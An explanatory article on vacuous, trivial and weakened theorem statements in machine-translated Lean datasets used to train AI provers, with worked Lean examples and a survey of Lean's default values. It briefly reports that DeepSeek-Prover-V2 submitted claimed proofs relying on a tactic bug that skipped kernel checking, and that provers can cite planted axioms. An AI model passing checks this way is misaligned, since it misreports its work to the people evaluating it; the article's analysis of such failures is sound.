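# Vacuous, trivial and degenerate statements in synthetic formal datasets

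## What a proof checker certifies and how theorem statements are produced in bulk

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematics written in a formal language. One such program is Lean, whose users share Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems. In recent years research groups have trained language models to write Lean proofs. Such a model or system, called a prover, needs far more statements to train on than people have written by hand. The groups therefore use other models to translate school, competition and textbook problems into Lean, a process called autoformalization. This produces hundreds of thousands or millions of formal statements, most of which nobody reads.

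Some of these statements are false. Others are true and have proofs that Lean accepts, but the proofs show little or nothing about the intended mathematics, because the hypotheses contradict each other, a single automated command proves the statement, or the statement claims less than the original problem. Such statements are degenerate. A faithful statement has the same meaning as the informal problem.

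### The parts of a Lean theorem

*Goedel-Prover* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of machine translation. The informal problem is to show that if the function f(x) = 2^|x| + 3x² + ax + 1 is even, then a = 0. One of the paper's models translated this into the statement below. The last three lines are one way to fill a placeholder in the published version.

```lean
theorem even_example (a : ℝ) (f : ℝ → ℝ)
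    (h₀ : ∀ x, f x = 2 ^ abs x + 3 * x ^ 2 + a * x + 1)
    (h₁ : ∀ x, f (-x) = f x) :
    a = 0 := by
  have h := h₁ 1
  rw [h₀, h₀, abs_neg] at h
  linarith
```

The first line declares the variables, a real number a and a function f from reals to reals. The hypotheses are h₀, which gives the formula for f, and h₁, which requires f to be even. The conclusion, a = 0, comes after the last colon before `:=`, which separates the statement from the proof that follows. The statement covers every a and f that satisfy both hypotheses. If no a and f satisfy them, the statement is still true because there is no case in which it could fail.

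The proof consists of three tactics, which are commands that each perform one proof step or a whole automated search. The first substitutes x = 1 into h₁ and obtains f(−1) = f(1). The second writes out f on both sides and replaces |−1| by |1|. The third, `linarith`, is an automatic solver for linear arithmetic, and it derives a = 0 from −a = a.

### What the kernel checks

Tactics make proofs easier to write. Lean uses them to build a proof term, a single expression that encodes the whole argument. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) give a small example in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, the paper on Google DeepMind's prover AlphaProof. For any propositions P and Q, if P and Q both hold, then Q and P both hold. The proof term is `fun P Q ⟨hp, hq⟩ ↦ ⟨hq, hp⟩`, a function that takes a proof of P paired with a proof of Q and returns the pair in the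 opposite order. In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof is a term of that type, so checking a proof means checking that the term has the right type.

The kernel is the small program that does this checking and, according to The Lean Language Reference, nothing else. Every tactic must produce a term for the kernel to check. A bug in a tactic or a model's mistake can therefore waste time, but a working kernel will reject any invalid proof that results.

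The guarantee applies to the formal statement as written in the file. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means, and assigns only the first question to Lean. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes five steps: someone poses an informal problem, a person or program formalizes it, a prover attempts a proof, the kernel accepts or rejects the attempt, and an evaluation script totals the results. Only the kernel's check provides mathematical certainty, and it does not catch errors made in formalizing the problem.

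### From informal problem to training data

Lin and colleagues started with 928,000 informal problems, most of them from Numina, a public collection of competition and school mathematics. They trained two autoformalization models, one on an existing set of paired informal and formal statements and the other on translations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (170,000 of 230,000 had compiled). Each model wrote eight candidate translations per problem. *Discover and Prove* (2026) points out that this kind of translation usually writes the answer into the statement, so that "find a" becomes "show that a = 0".

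Lean then compiles each candidate with the keyword `sorry` in place of a proof. Lean accepts `sorry` for any goal, so this step tests only syntax and types. On a single try, 77% of the first model's statements and 88% of the second's compiled. *Lean-GAP* (2026), a dataset of formalized graduate algebra problems, records machine translations that compile even though their conclusion is the constant `True` and nothing of the original problem remains.

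The third step checks whether each formal statement matches its source in meaning. Lin and colleagues had another language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compare the two four times, and they dropped the statement if fewer than two verdicts were favourable. Single candidates passed both compilation and this filter 46% of the time for the first model and 76% for the second. With eight candidates per problem, at least one passed for 82% and 96% of problems, respectively. Eight candidates also give a lenient judge eight chances to accept an unfaithful statement, so these higher figures are less reassuring than they look. The resulting dataset, Goedel-Pset-v1, contains 1.64 million statements, at most one per model for each problem.

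An existing prover then wrote 16 candidate proofs for each statement in the pool, to which Lin and colleagues had added 140,000 statements from an older collection, Lean Workbook. One pass over the full pool took six hours on 64 GPUs, plus ten hours on 8,000 CPUs to check the proofs. For each statement with at least one valid proof, they kept a valid proof at random, then trained a new prover on all the proofs collected so far. The new prover attempted the pool again, and they repeated the process for several rounds.

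This loop of attempting proofs, keeping what the checker accepts and retraining is called expert iteration. Over the rounds, as the pool grew, the number of solved statements outside Lean Workbook rose from 72,400 to 928,200. More than 700,000 statements were never proved, and the loop can't distinguish the hard ones from the false ones. Only a language model checks a statement's meaning, and it does so before the proof attempts. After that, any statement that a prover proves enters the training set, so repeated rounds exclude false statements but accumulate degenerate ones along with other true statements.

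Reinforcement learning uses the same signal more directly. The prover writes proofs, the checker's result is converted to a numerical reward, and training makes the model more likely to produce proofs with higher rewards. In one experiment, Lin and colleagues gave +8 for an accepted proof and −8 for a rejected one, on statements that their prover could solve in some attempts but at most half. For AlphaProof, which works on a larger scale, Hubert and colleagues generated some 80 million formal statements from about a million informal problems and randomly assigned the system to prove or disprove each one.

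AlphaProof's developers deliberately kept unfaithful translations, reasoning that any well-formed statement is a valid exercise. This is a fair argument for false translations, since disproving them takes real work. It is weaker for statements with contradictory hypotheses, although AlphaProof's scheduler does give less time to problems that the system proves repeatedly. It is hard to say how much unfaithful material was included. The translator got 60% of 50 representative International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems right on the first attempt.

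Xin, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-Prover*, an early system of this type, started from 869,659 problems and kept 712,073 statements after filters that included a search for contradictory hypotheses. They still found that at least 20% of their model's statements were incorrect. Tao and Xu (2026), in *TheoremForge*, ran a specialised translator and a specialised prover without further help on a small sample of hard problems. Of these problems, 92% yielded a statement that compiled, 16% yielded a proof, and 14% remained after a panel of language models compared the statements with their sources.

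Hand-written collections are much smaller. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 statements. People wrote and reviewed each one before an AI audit.

### Pass rates and the collections behind them

Success in both training and testing is measured by a pass rate. For a single statement, this is the share of attempts that end in an accepted proof, such as 14 out of 16 for the even-function theorem above. For a whole collection, it is usually the share of problems solved within k attempts, written pass@k. Lin and colleagues report that their prover solved 57.6% of a benchmark's problems at pass@32, which means that at least one of its 32 attempts at each of those problems produced an accepted proof.

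A few collections come up again and again in work on defective statements:

- miniF2F has 488 problems from high-school exercises and competitions up to the IMO, half for validation and half for testing.
- ProofNet has 371 exercises from undergraduate textbooks, mainly in analysis, algebra and topology.
- ProverBench has 325 problems, 15 of them from the 2024 and 2025 rounds of an American high-school contest and the rest from textbooks and tutorials.
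- CombiBench has 100 problems in combinatorics.
- FormalMATH has 5,560 problems, from olympiad to undergraduate level, which its makers autoformalized.
- Goedel-Pset-v1 is the training set of 1.64 million statements described above.

The best scores on the older benchmarks are close to the maximum, so a handful of faulty problems can determine which of two provers looks better. AlphaProof, for example, solved all but one of the 244 test problems (99.6%) in a corrected version of miniF2F.

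### Bad statements and bad proofs

Degenerate statements come in three kinds, and small changes to the even-function theorem produce each of them.

A vacuous statement is true only because its hypotheses can never all hold. If the translator had typed x³ for x², for example, evenness would require a = −3 at x = 1 and a = −12 at x = 2. These contradict each other, so any conclusion would follow, including both a = 0 and a = 7. A trivial statement is one that a fixed automated step can prove with little compute, or that has no content to prove, such as "some real number equals itself". A weakened statement follows from the intended claim but does not imply it, as when the conclusion is a ≤ 1 instead of a = 0.

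Lean's arithmetic can make a statement vacuous, trivial or degenerate without any visible mistake, because Lean assigns a default value where ordinary mathematics leaves an operation undefined. For example, it sets 1/0 to 0.

An unprovable statement, by contrast, is false or has no proof as written. Lin and colleagues' second translator produced an example from the same even-function problem. Its version introduces the function f, the formula for f and the hypothesis that f is even, in that order, and only then declares the real number a, just before the conclusion a = 0.

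The formula therefore uses the letter a before its declaration. By default, as Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn, Lean silently adds a variable for an undeclared name, so the file compiles with two different a's. The first is the coefficient in the formula, but the conclusion is about the second, an unrelated real number. If the coefficient is 0 and the other number is 5, the hypotheses hold but the conclusion fails.

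The prover solved this version in 0 of 16 attempts. The statement being false explains the gap between 14 and 0 better than formalization style, which is the explanation Lin and colleagues give. The same is probably true of their second example. The version that scored 0 takes the logarithm of a number x without assuming that x is positive, and the goal is to prove that x is positive. Mathlib defines the logarithm of a negative number as the logarithm of its absolute value, so x = −1/2 is a counterexample.

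Xin and colleagues dealt with false statements by searching for a proof of each statement and of its negation in parallel, stopping when either search succeeded. This saves computing time, but it cannot detect degenerate statements, which are true and so have no provable negation.

Proof checkers can have bugs. In July 2026 the Lean developers fixed a kernel bug that let a malicious program obtain a proof of False, and with it a proof of anything, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*. *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* recounts that a repository on the Collatz conjecture had also passed a week-old copy of nanoda, a second, independently written kernel, because nanoda had an unrelated bug. In September the developers fixed three more bugs that allowed a proof of False, all of which OpenAI's internal models had found. The Lean Language Reference's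 *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* notes that each requires deliberately constructed input. Upgrading the checker removes bugs like these, and an ordinary translated problem would not trigger them. A checker without bugs still accepts the proof of a degenerate statement, because that proof is correct.

A proof can also cheat when the statement is sound. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, the tactic `apply?` could report success even though the kernel had never checked the theorem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found at least three claimed proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that relied on this, one on miniF2F and two on PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems. If someone left an axiom in the problem file that asserts the result, a prover can also cite it.

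The strongest defence against such proofs is a tool called `comparator`. It takes a trusted file with the intended statement, checks that the submitted theorem matches it exactly, restricts the permitted axioms and can run several independent kernels. The Lean manual still lists human error in the trusted statement among the remaining risks. In an autoformalized dataset, a translation model generates that statement.

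## Statements whose hypotheses contradict each other

A Lean theorem with variables x, hypotheses H₁ to Hₖ and a conclusion C is vacuous if H₁(x), …, Hₖ(x) together imply False for every x. Because this condition doesn't depend on C, replacing C with its negation or an unrelated claim gives another true theorem.

### From a contradiction to any conclusion

Logicians call this the principle of explosion. Ammanamanchi and colleagues illustrate it with an integer that is both negative and positive. Here is their example with the property P declared and a proof added:

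```lean
theorem broken (P : ℤ → Prop) (x : ℤ)
    (h1 : x < 0) (h2 : x > 0) : P x := by
  exfalso
  omega
```

P can be any property of integers, and the hypotheses give no information about it. The tactic `exfalso` replaces the goal `P x` with False. Then `omega`, a solver for linear arithmetic on whole numbers, derives False from h1 and h2. The same two lines would also prove that x does not have property P. The kernel accepts the `exfalso` step because False is a type with no terms. To derive another claim from a proof of False, Lean requires one argument for each way of constructing that proof, and there are no such ways.

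Contradictory hypotheses can make an otherwise false statement provable. Xin and colleagues give a model-generated statement about a real number θ that concludes θ = 5π/3. One hypothesis is tan θ = 2√3, which on its own would make the statement false because the tangent of 5π/3 is −√3. But the other hypothesis, h₀, requires every complex number z to satisfy z² = −1, z³ = −1 and z⁶ = 1. Setting z = 1 gives 1 = −1, and the single line `simpa using h₀ 1` proves False.

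Contradictory hypotheses also complicate disproof. The negation of a whole vacuous theorem has no proof, but the parallel search that Xin and colleagues use keeps the hypotheses and negates only the conclusion. If the hypotheses contradict each other, both the original statement and this negated version can be proved. Xin and colleagues nevertheless treat a proof of the negated version as conclusive evidence that the original has no proof, an inference that is sound only if the hypotheses are consistent.

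People sometimes call a statement's premises contradictory when the statement is simply false. *Ax-Prover* (2025), which describes an agent-based prover, reports an autoformalized problem about four distinct primes below 100. The system's proof sketch began by calling the premises contradictory, because the sum had to be 17 and not 190, and the system then proved the negation. The primes 2, 3, 5 and 7 add up to 17, so they apparently satisfy the hypotheses and refute the conclusion, which would make the statement unprovable rather than vacuous.

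### A quantifier in the wrong place

The longest example in Xin and colleagues' paper starts from a problem about a determinant. The problem gives a real number D and the condition that, for non-zero real numbers a, b and c, the matrix with rows (a, b, c), (1, 4, 9) and (3, 1, 2) has determinant D. It asks for a proof that D² = 154. The model translated it like this:

```lean
example (D : ℝ)
    (h₀ : ∀ a b c : ℝ, a ≠ 0 ∧ b ≠ 0 ∧ c ≠ 0 →
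      Matrix.det ![![a, b, c], ![1, 4, 9], ![3, 1, 2]] = D) :
    D ^ 2 = 154
```

Expanding the determinant along the first row gives

a(4·2 − 9·1) − b(1·2 − 9·3) + c(1·1 − 4·3) = −a + 25b − 11c.

The hypothesis h₀ requires this expression to equal the same D for all non-zero a, b and c. But it equals 13 when a = b = c = 1, and 12 when a = 2 and b = c = 1. No real number D satisfies h₀, so h₀ implies D² = 154 and also D² = 155.

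The error is the position of `∀ a b c`. In the even-function theorem of the previous section, `∀ x` inside the hypothesis was correct because a function's formula holds at every x. Here a, b and c are fixed unknowns, so they belong with D among the theorem's variables. The hypothesis would then apply to one triple at a time.

Xin and colleagues propose a correction that takes non-zero a, b and c as variables, defines D as the determinant and keeps the conclusion D² = 154. This version is false, because a = b = c = 1 gives D = 13 and D² = 169. The correction replaces a vacuous statement with an unprovable one, and the fault probably comes from the informal problem, which gives no reason for D² to be 154. They also suggest looking for particular values that satisfy the equation, or showing that there are none. Such values exist, for example b = c = 1 and a = 14 − √154, which give D = √154.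 But proving that some non-zero a, b and c give D² = 154 is a different and much easier problem.

Moving the quantifier would not make the hypotheses of the statement about θ consistent either. Even for a single z, z² = −1 implies z⁶ = −1, which contradicts z⁶ = 1.

### Boundary cases and indices

Problem C6 from the 2011 IMO Shortlist concerns an infinite periodic word W in the letters a and b. Its minimal period N is greater than 2ⁿ, for a positive integer n. A finite non-empty word U is ubiquitous if Ua, Ub, aU and bU all appear somewhere in W, and the task is to prove that there are at least n ubiquitous words. An early CombiBench version represented W as a function from the integers to a two-element set and described N with three hypotheses:

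```lean
(hN : 2 ^ n.1 < N)
(hW : Function.Periodic W N)
(hW' : ∀ N' < N, ¬Function.Periodic W N')
```

The last one, hW′, was the translator's attempt to express that N is the smallest period. It contradicts hN, in four steps:

1. Mathlib defines a function f as periodic with period c if f(x + c) = f(x) for all x. The definition allows c = 0.
2. For c = 0 the condition becomes W(x + 0) = W(x), which holds for every word. So 0 is a period of W.
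3. By hN, N is greater than 2ⁿ and therefore greater than 0, so hW′ applies to N′ = 0.
4. According to hW′, then, 0 is not a period of W.

A short proof can use this directly:

```lean
  exfalso
  have h : 0 < N := Nat.zero_lt_of_lt hN
  exact hW' 0 h (by intro z; simp)
```

Ubiquitous words never come up. The repair is to require 0 < N′ in hW′, and CombiBench's makers have since corrected the problem.

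Such an error may survive review because mathematicians read "period" as "positive period" without noticing. In Liu's announcement thread, *CombiBench* (2025), a member of the team wrote that at least two reviewers had checked every problem before release. By then, Bhavik Mehta, a Lean user, had looked at three problems and found obvious mistakes in two.

Numbering causes a related failure. One competition problem has positive real numbers a₁ < a₂ < … < aₙ and adds the convention aₙ₊₁ = a₁, so that the numbers form a cycle. Ammanamanchi and colleagues quote the translation's hypotheses:

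```lean
{n : ℕ} (a : Fin (n+1) → ℝ)
(ha : StrictMono a) (han : a n = a 0)
```

The type `Fin (n+1)` contains the indices 0 to n, one more than the problem has numbers. The translator used the extra index for the repeated term. But `StrictMono a` makes the whole sequence strictly increasing, including the repeated term, so a₀ < aₙ, which contradicts the hypothesis `han` that aₙ = a₀. A better translation would use `Fin n`, where addition wraps around from the last index to the first, so the cycle would need no separate hypothesis.

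Ammanamanchi and colleagues give their language-model auditors this item as the model case of contradictory premises. Strictly speaking, its hypotheses are consistent when n = 0, because the sequence then has a single term, nothing has to increase, and han reduces to a₀ = a₀. They imply False for every n ≥ 1, so a proof only has to deal with a sequence of length one and can dismiss everything else by contradiction. The item is as worthless in practice as a vacuous one, but a test that looks only for a proof of False would not flag it.

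Lean's rounding of whole-number division also produces contradictory hypotheses, which the next section takes up with the other default values.

### An axiom about every map at once

A file can also contain a contradiction outside the theorem. In *ProverBench* (Rute, 2025), a discussion on the Lean community's chat forum, Alex Meiburg pointed to a problem about a linear map T from pairs of integers to integers. Given T(1, 0) = 3 and T(0, 1) = −5, the task is to show that T(x, y) = 3x − 5y. The benchmark file declares T, states the two given values as axioms named T10 and T01, and leaves the formula as a lemma to prove. The declaration and the first axiom are:

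```lean
variable (T : ℤ × ℤ →+ ℤ)

axiom T10 : T (1, 0) = 3
```

The arrow `→+` stands for a map that preserves addition. Lean's `variable` adds T as a fresh argument to each later declaration that mentions it, whereas "let T be a map" on paper fixes one map for the rest of the problem. T10 is therefore the claim that *every* additive map sends (1, 0) to 3. The map that sends everything to 0 is a counterexample, and Eric Wieser used it to prove False in one line, `cases T10 0`, without needing T01. Here `T10 0` applies the axiom to the zero map and yields 0 = 3, and the tactic `cases` closes the goal because there is no way for that equation to hold.

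The lemma's own hypotheses don't contradict each other, but it is false without the axioms, again because of the zero map. Adding the axioms makes it provable, along with every other statement. The definition of vacuity therefore has to count the axioms in a file as hypotheses of every theorem that can use them. Unlike a contradiction in one theorem's hypotheses, a contradiction in the axioms also makes every later theorem vacuous, both in the file and in any file that imports it.

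Some of ProverBench's axioms seem to come from problems in several parts. As Thomas Zhu explained in the same thread, the formalization proves the result of part (a) as a theorem in one item and assumes it as an axiom in the item for part (b). Sabbir Rahman replied that a hypothesis would do there. The same advice, which came some hours before Wieser's derivation, repairs the linear map:

```lean
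theorem T_expression (T : ℤ × ℤ →+ ℤ)
    (T10 : T (1, 0) = 3) (T01 : T (0, 1) = -5) (x y : ℤ) :
    T (x, y) = 3 * x - 5 * y
```

T10 and T01 now concern the same map. The map T(x, y) = 3x − 5y satisfies both hypotheses, so they no longer contradict each other and the theorem is not vacuous. The theorem also means the same as the original problem.

### When the contradiction belongs there

A statement is vacuous if its hypotheses alone imply False. Many proofs of non-vacuous statements also derive False, but they use additional assumptions. For example, a proof by contradiction that n is even whenever n² is even assumes that n is odd and derives False from this assumption together with the hypothesis. The hypothesis alone is consistent, since n = 2 satisfies it. A check for vacuity should therefore examine the statement before the proof begins, because contradictory hypotheses are normal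 in the middle of a proof, such as when it splits into cases and one of them is impossible.

*On Reasoning-Centric LLM-based Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) includes instructions for a model to check proof goals for common problems, the first of which is contradictory hypotheses. Its example has the hypotheses n = 0 and n = 1 and the goal n + 1 = 2. The instructions describe the goal as unprovable in practice and the state as impossible to reach in a valid proof. Both descriptions are wrong, because case splits routinely lead to such states, and `exfalso` followed by an arithmetic solver proves the goal. A prover that abandoned these states would throw away correct proofs.

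A theorem whose variables range only over an empty type is also vacuous. For example, `Fin 0` is the type of natural numbers below 0, so any claim about all of its elements is true. False hypotheses make a theorem vacuous in the same way, because in Lean a hypothesis `h : P` is a variable that stands for a proof of P, and a false P is a type with no elements. A theorem about `Fin n` for every n includes the empty case n = 0, just as a theorem about all finite sets includes the empty set, and this is not a defect. In the translation of the cyclic sequence, however, n = 0 is the only case in which anything satisfies the hypotheses.

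Fermat's Last Theorem is the most serious objection to the definition. In the wording of Bailey (2026), in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*, no positive integers a, b, c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n > 2. One natural way to write this in Lean is:

```lean
theorem flt (a b c n : ℕ) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hc : 0 < c)
    (hn : 2 < n) (h : a ^ n + b ^ n = c ^ n) : False
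```

The hypotheses of Fermat's Last Theorem imply False, so the theorem is vacuous by the definition. Yet it went unproved for 358 years, until Andrew Wiles published a proof of some 129 pages in 1995. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, reports that in September 2026 one of Anthropic's internal models completed a formal proof in Lean. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* that this took 11 days.

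Replacing the conclusion False with an irrelevant one, such as a = 7, would not make the theorem any easier to prove. If (a, b, c) were a solution for some n, then (2a, 2b, 2c) would be another, and the altered theorem would give both a = 7 and 2a = 7. These contradict each other, so the altered theorem implies the original in a couple of lines.

Part of the difficulty is that vacuity depends on where the equation appears. With the equation in the conclusion, as aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ, the statement is not vacuous, because a = b = c = 1 and n = 3 satisfy the remaining hypotheses. But the two versions have the same meaning, since Lean defines p ≠ q as "p = q implies False", and one proof step converts either into the other. A dataset that always puts claims of non-existence in the conclusion would mostly avoid the problem, because contradictory hypotheses would then usually be accidents.

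Translators don't follow such a rule consistently, however, so whether contradictory hypotheses are a defect depends on the intention behind the statement. They are a defect if the hypotheses were meant to be satisfiable, as in the determinant problem, where a, b, c and D are assumed to exist. Fermat's claim is that the numbers do not exist, and in statements like this the contradiction is the theorem itself. Telling the two cases apart requires the informal problem, because the Lean code alone doesn't always settle it, although a conclusion of False is a strong hint that the contradiction is intended.

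The depth of a contradiction can be judged without knowing the source, but it is not a reliable test of whether the contradiction is intended, for either shallow or deep contradictions. In most of the defective items above, a single substitution exposes the contradiction (z = 1, N′ = 0 or the zero map), whereas deriving the one in Fermat's Last Theorem took 13 million lines of Lean. However, Mathlib also contains many small lemmas whose contradictions are shallow and intended, such as `lt_irrefl`, which states that no number is less than itself.

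*Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) describes the opposite case, a deep contradiction that nobody intended. Mei and Douglas were formalizing the NIST Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, which has an entry on the zeros of the Fresnel integral C(z), the integral of cos(πt²/2) from 0 to z. According to the entry, C has infinitely many zeros zₙ = xₙ + iyₙ in the first quadrant, where both parts are positive. The entry orders them by increasing absolute value and gives approximations for large n, with xₙ growing roughly like √(4n − 1) and yₙ shrinking towards 0. The Lean version assumed a sequence that contains every first-quadrant zero, with strictly increasing *real parts*.

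No such sequence exists. If x + iy is a zero of C, then so is its mirror image y + ix. Zeros far from the origin lie close to the real axis, so their mirror images have arbitrarily small real parts. At least one of these mirror images has a smaller real part than the first term of the sequence. The sequence has to include it, but the real parts only increase from the first term on. Every language-model judge that Mei and Douglas tried accepted the translation as faithful, and a proof compiled. They found the contradiction when they reviewed the proof.

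Mei and Douglas attribute the error to using real parts where the source has absolute values. Restoring the absolute values would still leave a defective statement, as the obvious correction did for the determinant. A zero and its mirror image have the same absolute value, so no strictly increasing list can contain both. The reference work's wording does not account for the mirror images, and a consistent Lean version has to exclude them, for instance by keeping only zeros with y < x.

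The depth of a contradiction affects how much a vacuous proof can show. A prover that sets N′ = 0 has shown nothing about periodic words. The contradiction between the Fresnel hypotheses depends on distant zeros approaching the real axis, which is part of the intended result, though the proof can skip the approximations themselves. Depth also limits what any check can find. No algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has integer solutions, so none can decide for every statement whether its hypotheses are consistent. A short automated search for False will find most shallow contradictions, intended or not, but miss cases like the Fresnel zeros.

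## Natural-number subtraction, integer division and other operations that return default values

In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers must return a natural number, so 8 − 20 is 0 rather than −12. Many other operations in Lean and Mathlib also return default values, which Lean users call junk values. A translation can therefore match the original formula symbol for symbol but have a different meaning.

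### The values that Lean returns

The Lean Language Reference's *Natural Numbers* and The Lean Language Reference's *Integers* define the operations on whole numbers. Mathlib defines the others.

| Operation | Value in Lean | Example |
|---|---|---|
| a − b, natural numbers | max(a − b, 0), with the difference computed in the integers | 8 − 20 = 0 |
| a / b, natural numbers, b > 0 | the quotient, rounded down | 21 / 5 = 4 |
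| a / b, integers, b ≠ 0 | the quotient that leaves a remainder of at least 0 and less than the absolute value of b | −7 / 2 = −4 |
| a / 0, whole or real numbers | 0 | 5 / 0 = 0 |
| a mod 0, whole numbers | a | 5 mod 0 = 5 |
| √x, x < 0 | 0 | √(−4) = 0 |
| log x, x < 0 | log(−x) | log(−2) = log 2 |
| derivative or integral that does not exist | 0 | the absolute value function has derivative 0 at 0 |
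| infinite sum that diverges | 0 | 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … = 0 |

Lean's integer division rounds down if the divisor is positive and up if it is negative, so −7 / 2 = −4 and 7 / (−2) = −3, both with remainder 1. Ammanamanchi and colleagues state that it rounds towards zero, which would make −7 / 2 equal to −3, but a separate function, `Int.tdiv`, does that. The mistake may come from Lean's history, because `/` rounded towards zero in early versions. According to Lean's source notes, the developers changed it to match Mathlib and SMT-LIB, a standard for automated solvers, and because the present rule often makes reasoning easier. The choice of rule can affect whether a statement is true. For example, (n / 2) · 2 ≤ n holds for every integer n under Lean's rule, but with rounding towards zero it fails for n = −7.

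Ammanamanchi and colleagues also say that Lean's logarithm returns 0 for every negative number and that its arcsine returns 0 for every number outside the interval from −1 to 1. In *Opaque junk values for partial functions* (Voss, 2023), a discussion on the Lean chat forum, Joseph Myers explains that several of Lean's real functions instead return the real part of the corresponding complex function. For example, the complex logarithm of −2 is log 2 + πi, so Lean's real logarithm of −2 is log 2.

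*Seed-Prover 1.5* (Chen, Chen, Du and colleagues, 2025) repeats the error about logarithms. The system splits a proof into lemmas and uses a language model, which is given a list of default values, to check whether each lemma is provable. According to the list, log(x²) = 2 log x fails at x = −2 because log 4 is not 0. In Mathlib, both sides equal log 4 at x = −2, and the equation holds for every real x. A model that relied on the list would reject a lemma that is provable in Lean.

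Some default values are harder to anticipate. In *Documenting lean pitfalls* (Voss, 2025), Alex Meiburg mentions that 1 / 5 = 1 in the type of positive natural numbers, which has no 0 to return. Floris van Doorn gives a proof that the least upper bound of the real numbers below −3 is 0 when written in one natural Lean notation. For each real x, that notation takes a least upper bound over all proofs that x < −3, and then it takes the least upper bound of the results over all x. There is no proof that 37 < −3, so the inner bound for 37 is taken over an empty set and defaults to 0, which raises the outer bound from −3 to 0. Voss started this list partly because Jason Rute had asked for a document warning AI researchers about such pitfalls.

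### Why proof assistants make operations total

A Lean function has a fixed type. Division on the real numbers takes two real numbers and returns a real number, so it needs a value for every pair, including pairs with divisor 0. A function with a value for every input of its type is called total.

Instead of returning a default value, division could take a third argument, a proof that the divisor is not 0. Paulson (2021), in *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?*, traces this idea to AUTOMATH, an early proof-checking system. Mulligan (2015) explains in *618*, a mailing-list post, that the proof assistant Agda works this way. The PVS system instead lets users restrict the divisor to a type of non-zero numbers. Division could also return either a number or a marker for "no result".

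These designs make ordinary formulas laborious to write. In *Division by zero; integrating non-integrable functions* (Boldt, 2025), a newcomer asks the Lean community whether default values are worth the risk. Jireh Loreaux replies that they are and suggests trying to write 1 / (2/3 + 4/5) with the Mathlib operator that accepts only invertible divisors. Just stating the formula this way requires showing that 3, 5 and 2/3 + 4/5 are all non-zero.

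Default values also shorten theorems. The law (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c needs no condition on c, because for c = 0 it reduces to 0 = 0 + 0. Some laws, such as x/x = 1, still require x to be non-zero. Zero is the only value of 1/0 for which taking the inverse twice returns every number, including 0, to itself. If 1/0 were non-zero, its inverse would also be non-zero, so inverting 0 twice would not return 0.

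The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL also has x/0 = 0. Paulson argues that, at worst, the division symbol stands for a slightly unusual operation with a perfectly good definition. Theorems that don't mention division are unaffected. Some other operations have no known default value. For example, if a sequence has no limit, the limit operators in Isabelle and Mathlib denote some unknown value, so a user can prove only what holds for every value.

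Rocq, formerly called Coq, has a/0 = 0 too, but its value for a mod 0 has varied. Tiwari's *Division and Mod by 0* quotes the rule a mod 0 = 0 from Rocq's integer library. Rocq's *Library Coq.Numbers.Natural.Abstract.NDiv0*, which covers natural numbers, uses a mod 0 = a, as Lean does. With this value, the identity a = b · (a/b) + (a mod b) also holds when b = 0, whereas with a mod 0 = 0 it would hold there only if a = 0.

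Default values do not allow a proof assistant to accept an invalid proof. In Boldt's discussion, Bhavik Mehta points out that the familiar "proofs" of 1 = 0 fail in Lean, because they cancel a factor of 0 and the cancellation theorem requires a non-zero factor. Mehta concedes that there is a danger of correctly proving a dubious statement. A reply to Tiwari argues similarly that a formula in Rocq means the same as on paper as long as it never divides by 0, and that the writer is responsible for checking this on paper too.

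That argument is convincing for a library whose authors know the conventions, but a translation model may not do the checking, and people never read most of its statements. A library can also compensate with related theorems, which a statement in a training set usually lacks. Boldt worried about a theorem that equates two integrals without assuming that either exists, since one side might be 0 only by default. Sébastien Gouëzel replied that the preceding theorem in Mathlib covers this by showing that the functions on the two sides are either both integrable or both not.

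Lean users disagree about default values. In the 2023 discussion, Voss proposed hiding them so that nobody could prove equations such as 1 − 2 = 3 − 6. Gabriel Ebner objected that a hidden value is still a number of the right type, so absurd theorems such as (a/0)² + 1 > 0 would remain provable. Reid Barton rejected default values altogether. Barton argued that users nearly always need to know that their expressions are well defined, and that if operations required proofs of this as arguments, later automation could use those proofs.

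Barton's argument is stronger for machine translation than for a library, because a missing guard would stop the file from compiling. But requiring guards would not catch every error. The best-documented example, a problem in miniF2F, divides 1 by 4, which would pass a check for division by zero.

### A hypothesis that reduces to 1 = 1/5

The problem mathd_algebra_275 gives (⁴√11)^(3x−3) = 1/5 and asks for (⁴√11)^(6x+2). Since 6x + 2 = 2(3x − 3) + 8, the answer is (1/5)² · 11² = 121/25. The version that several research groups used looks like this:

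```lean
theorem mathd_algebra_275 (x : ℝ)
    (h : ((11 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 4)) ^ (3 * x - 3) = 1 / 5) :
    ((11 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 4)) ^ (6 * x + 2) = 121 / 25 := by sorry
```

The translator wrote the fourth root as a power with exponent 1/4. Lean treats a bare numeral as a natural number unless the context requires another type, and an exponent can be a natural number even when the base is real. So 1 / 4 is natural-number division, which gives 0. The 1 / 5 in the same line is a real number because it must match the real number on the left of the equation.

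The inner power is then 11⁰ = 1, and 1 raised to the power 3x − 3 is still 1, so the hypothesis h becomes 1 = 1/5. No x satisfies it, so the theorem is vacuous. The single command `norm_num at h` completes the proof by evaluating the numbers and finding the contradiction. Any proof has to use the contradiction, because the conclusion reduces to 1 = 121/25, which is false.

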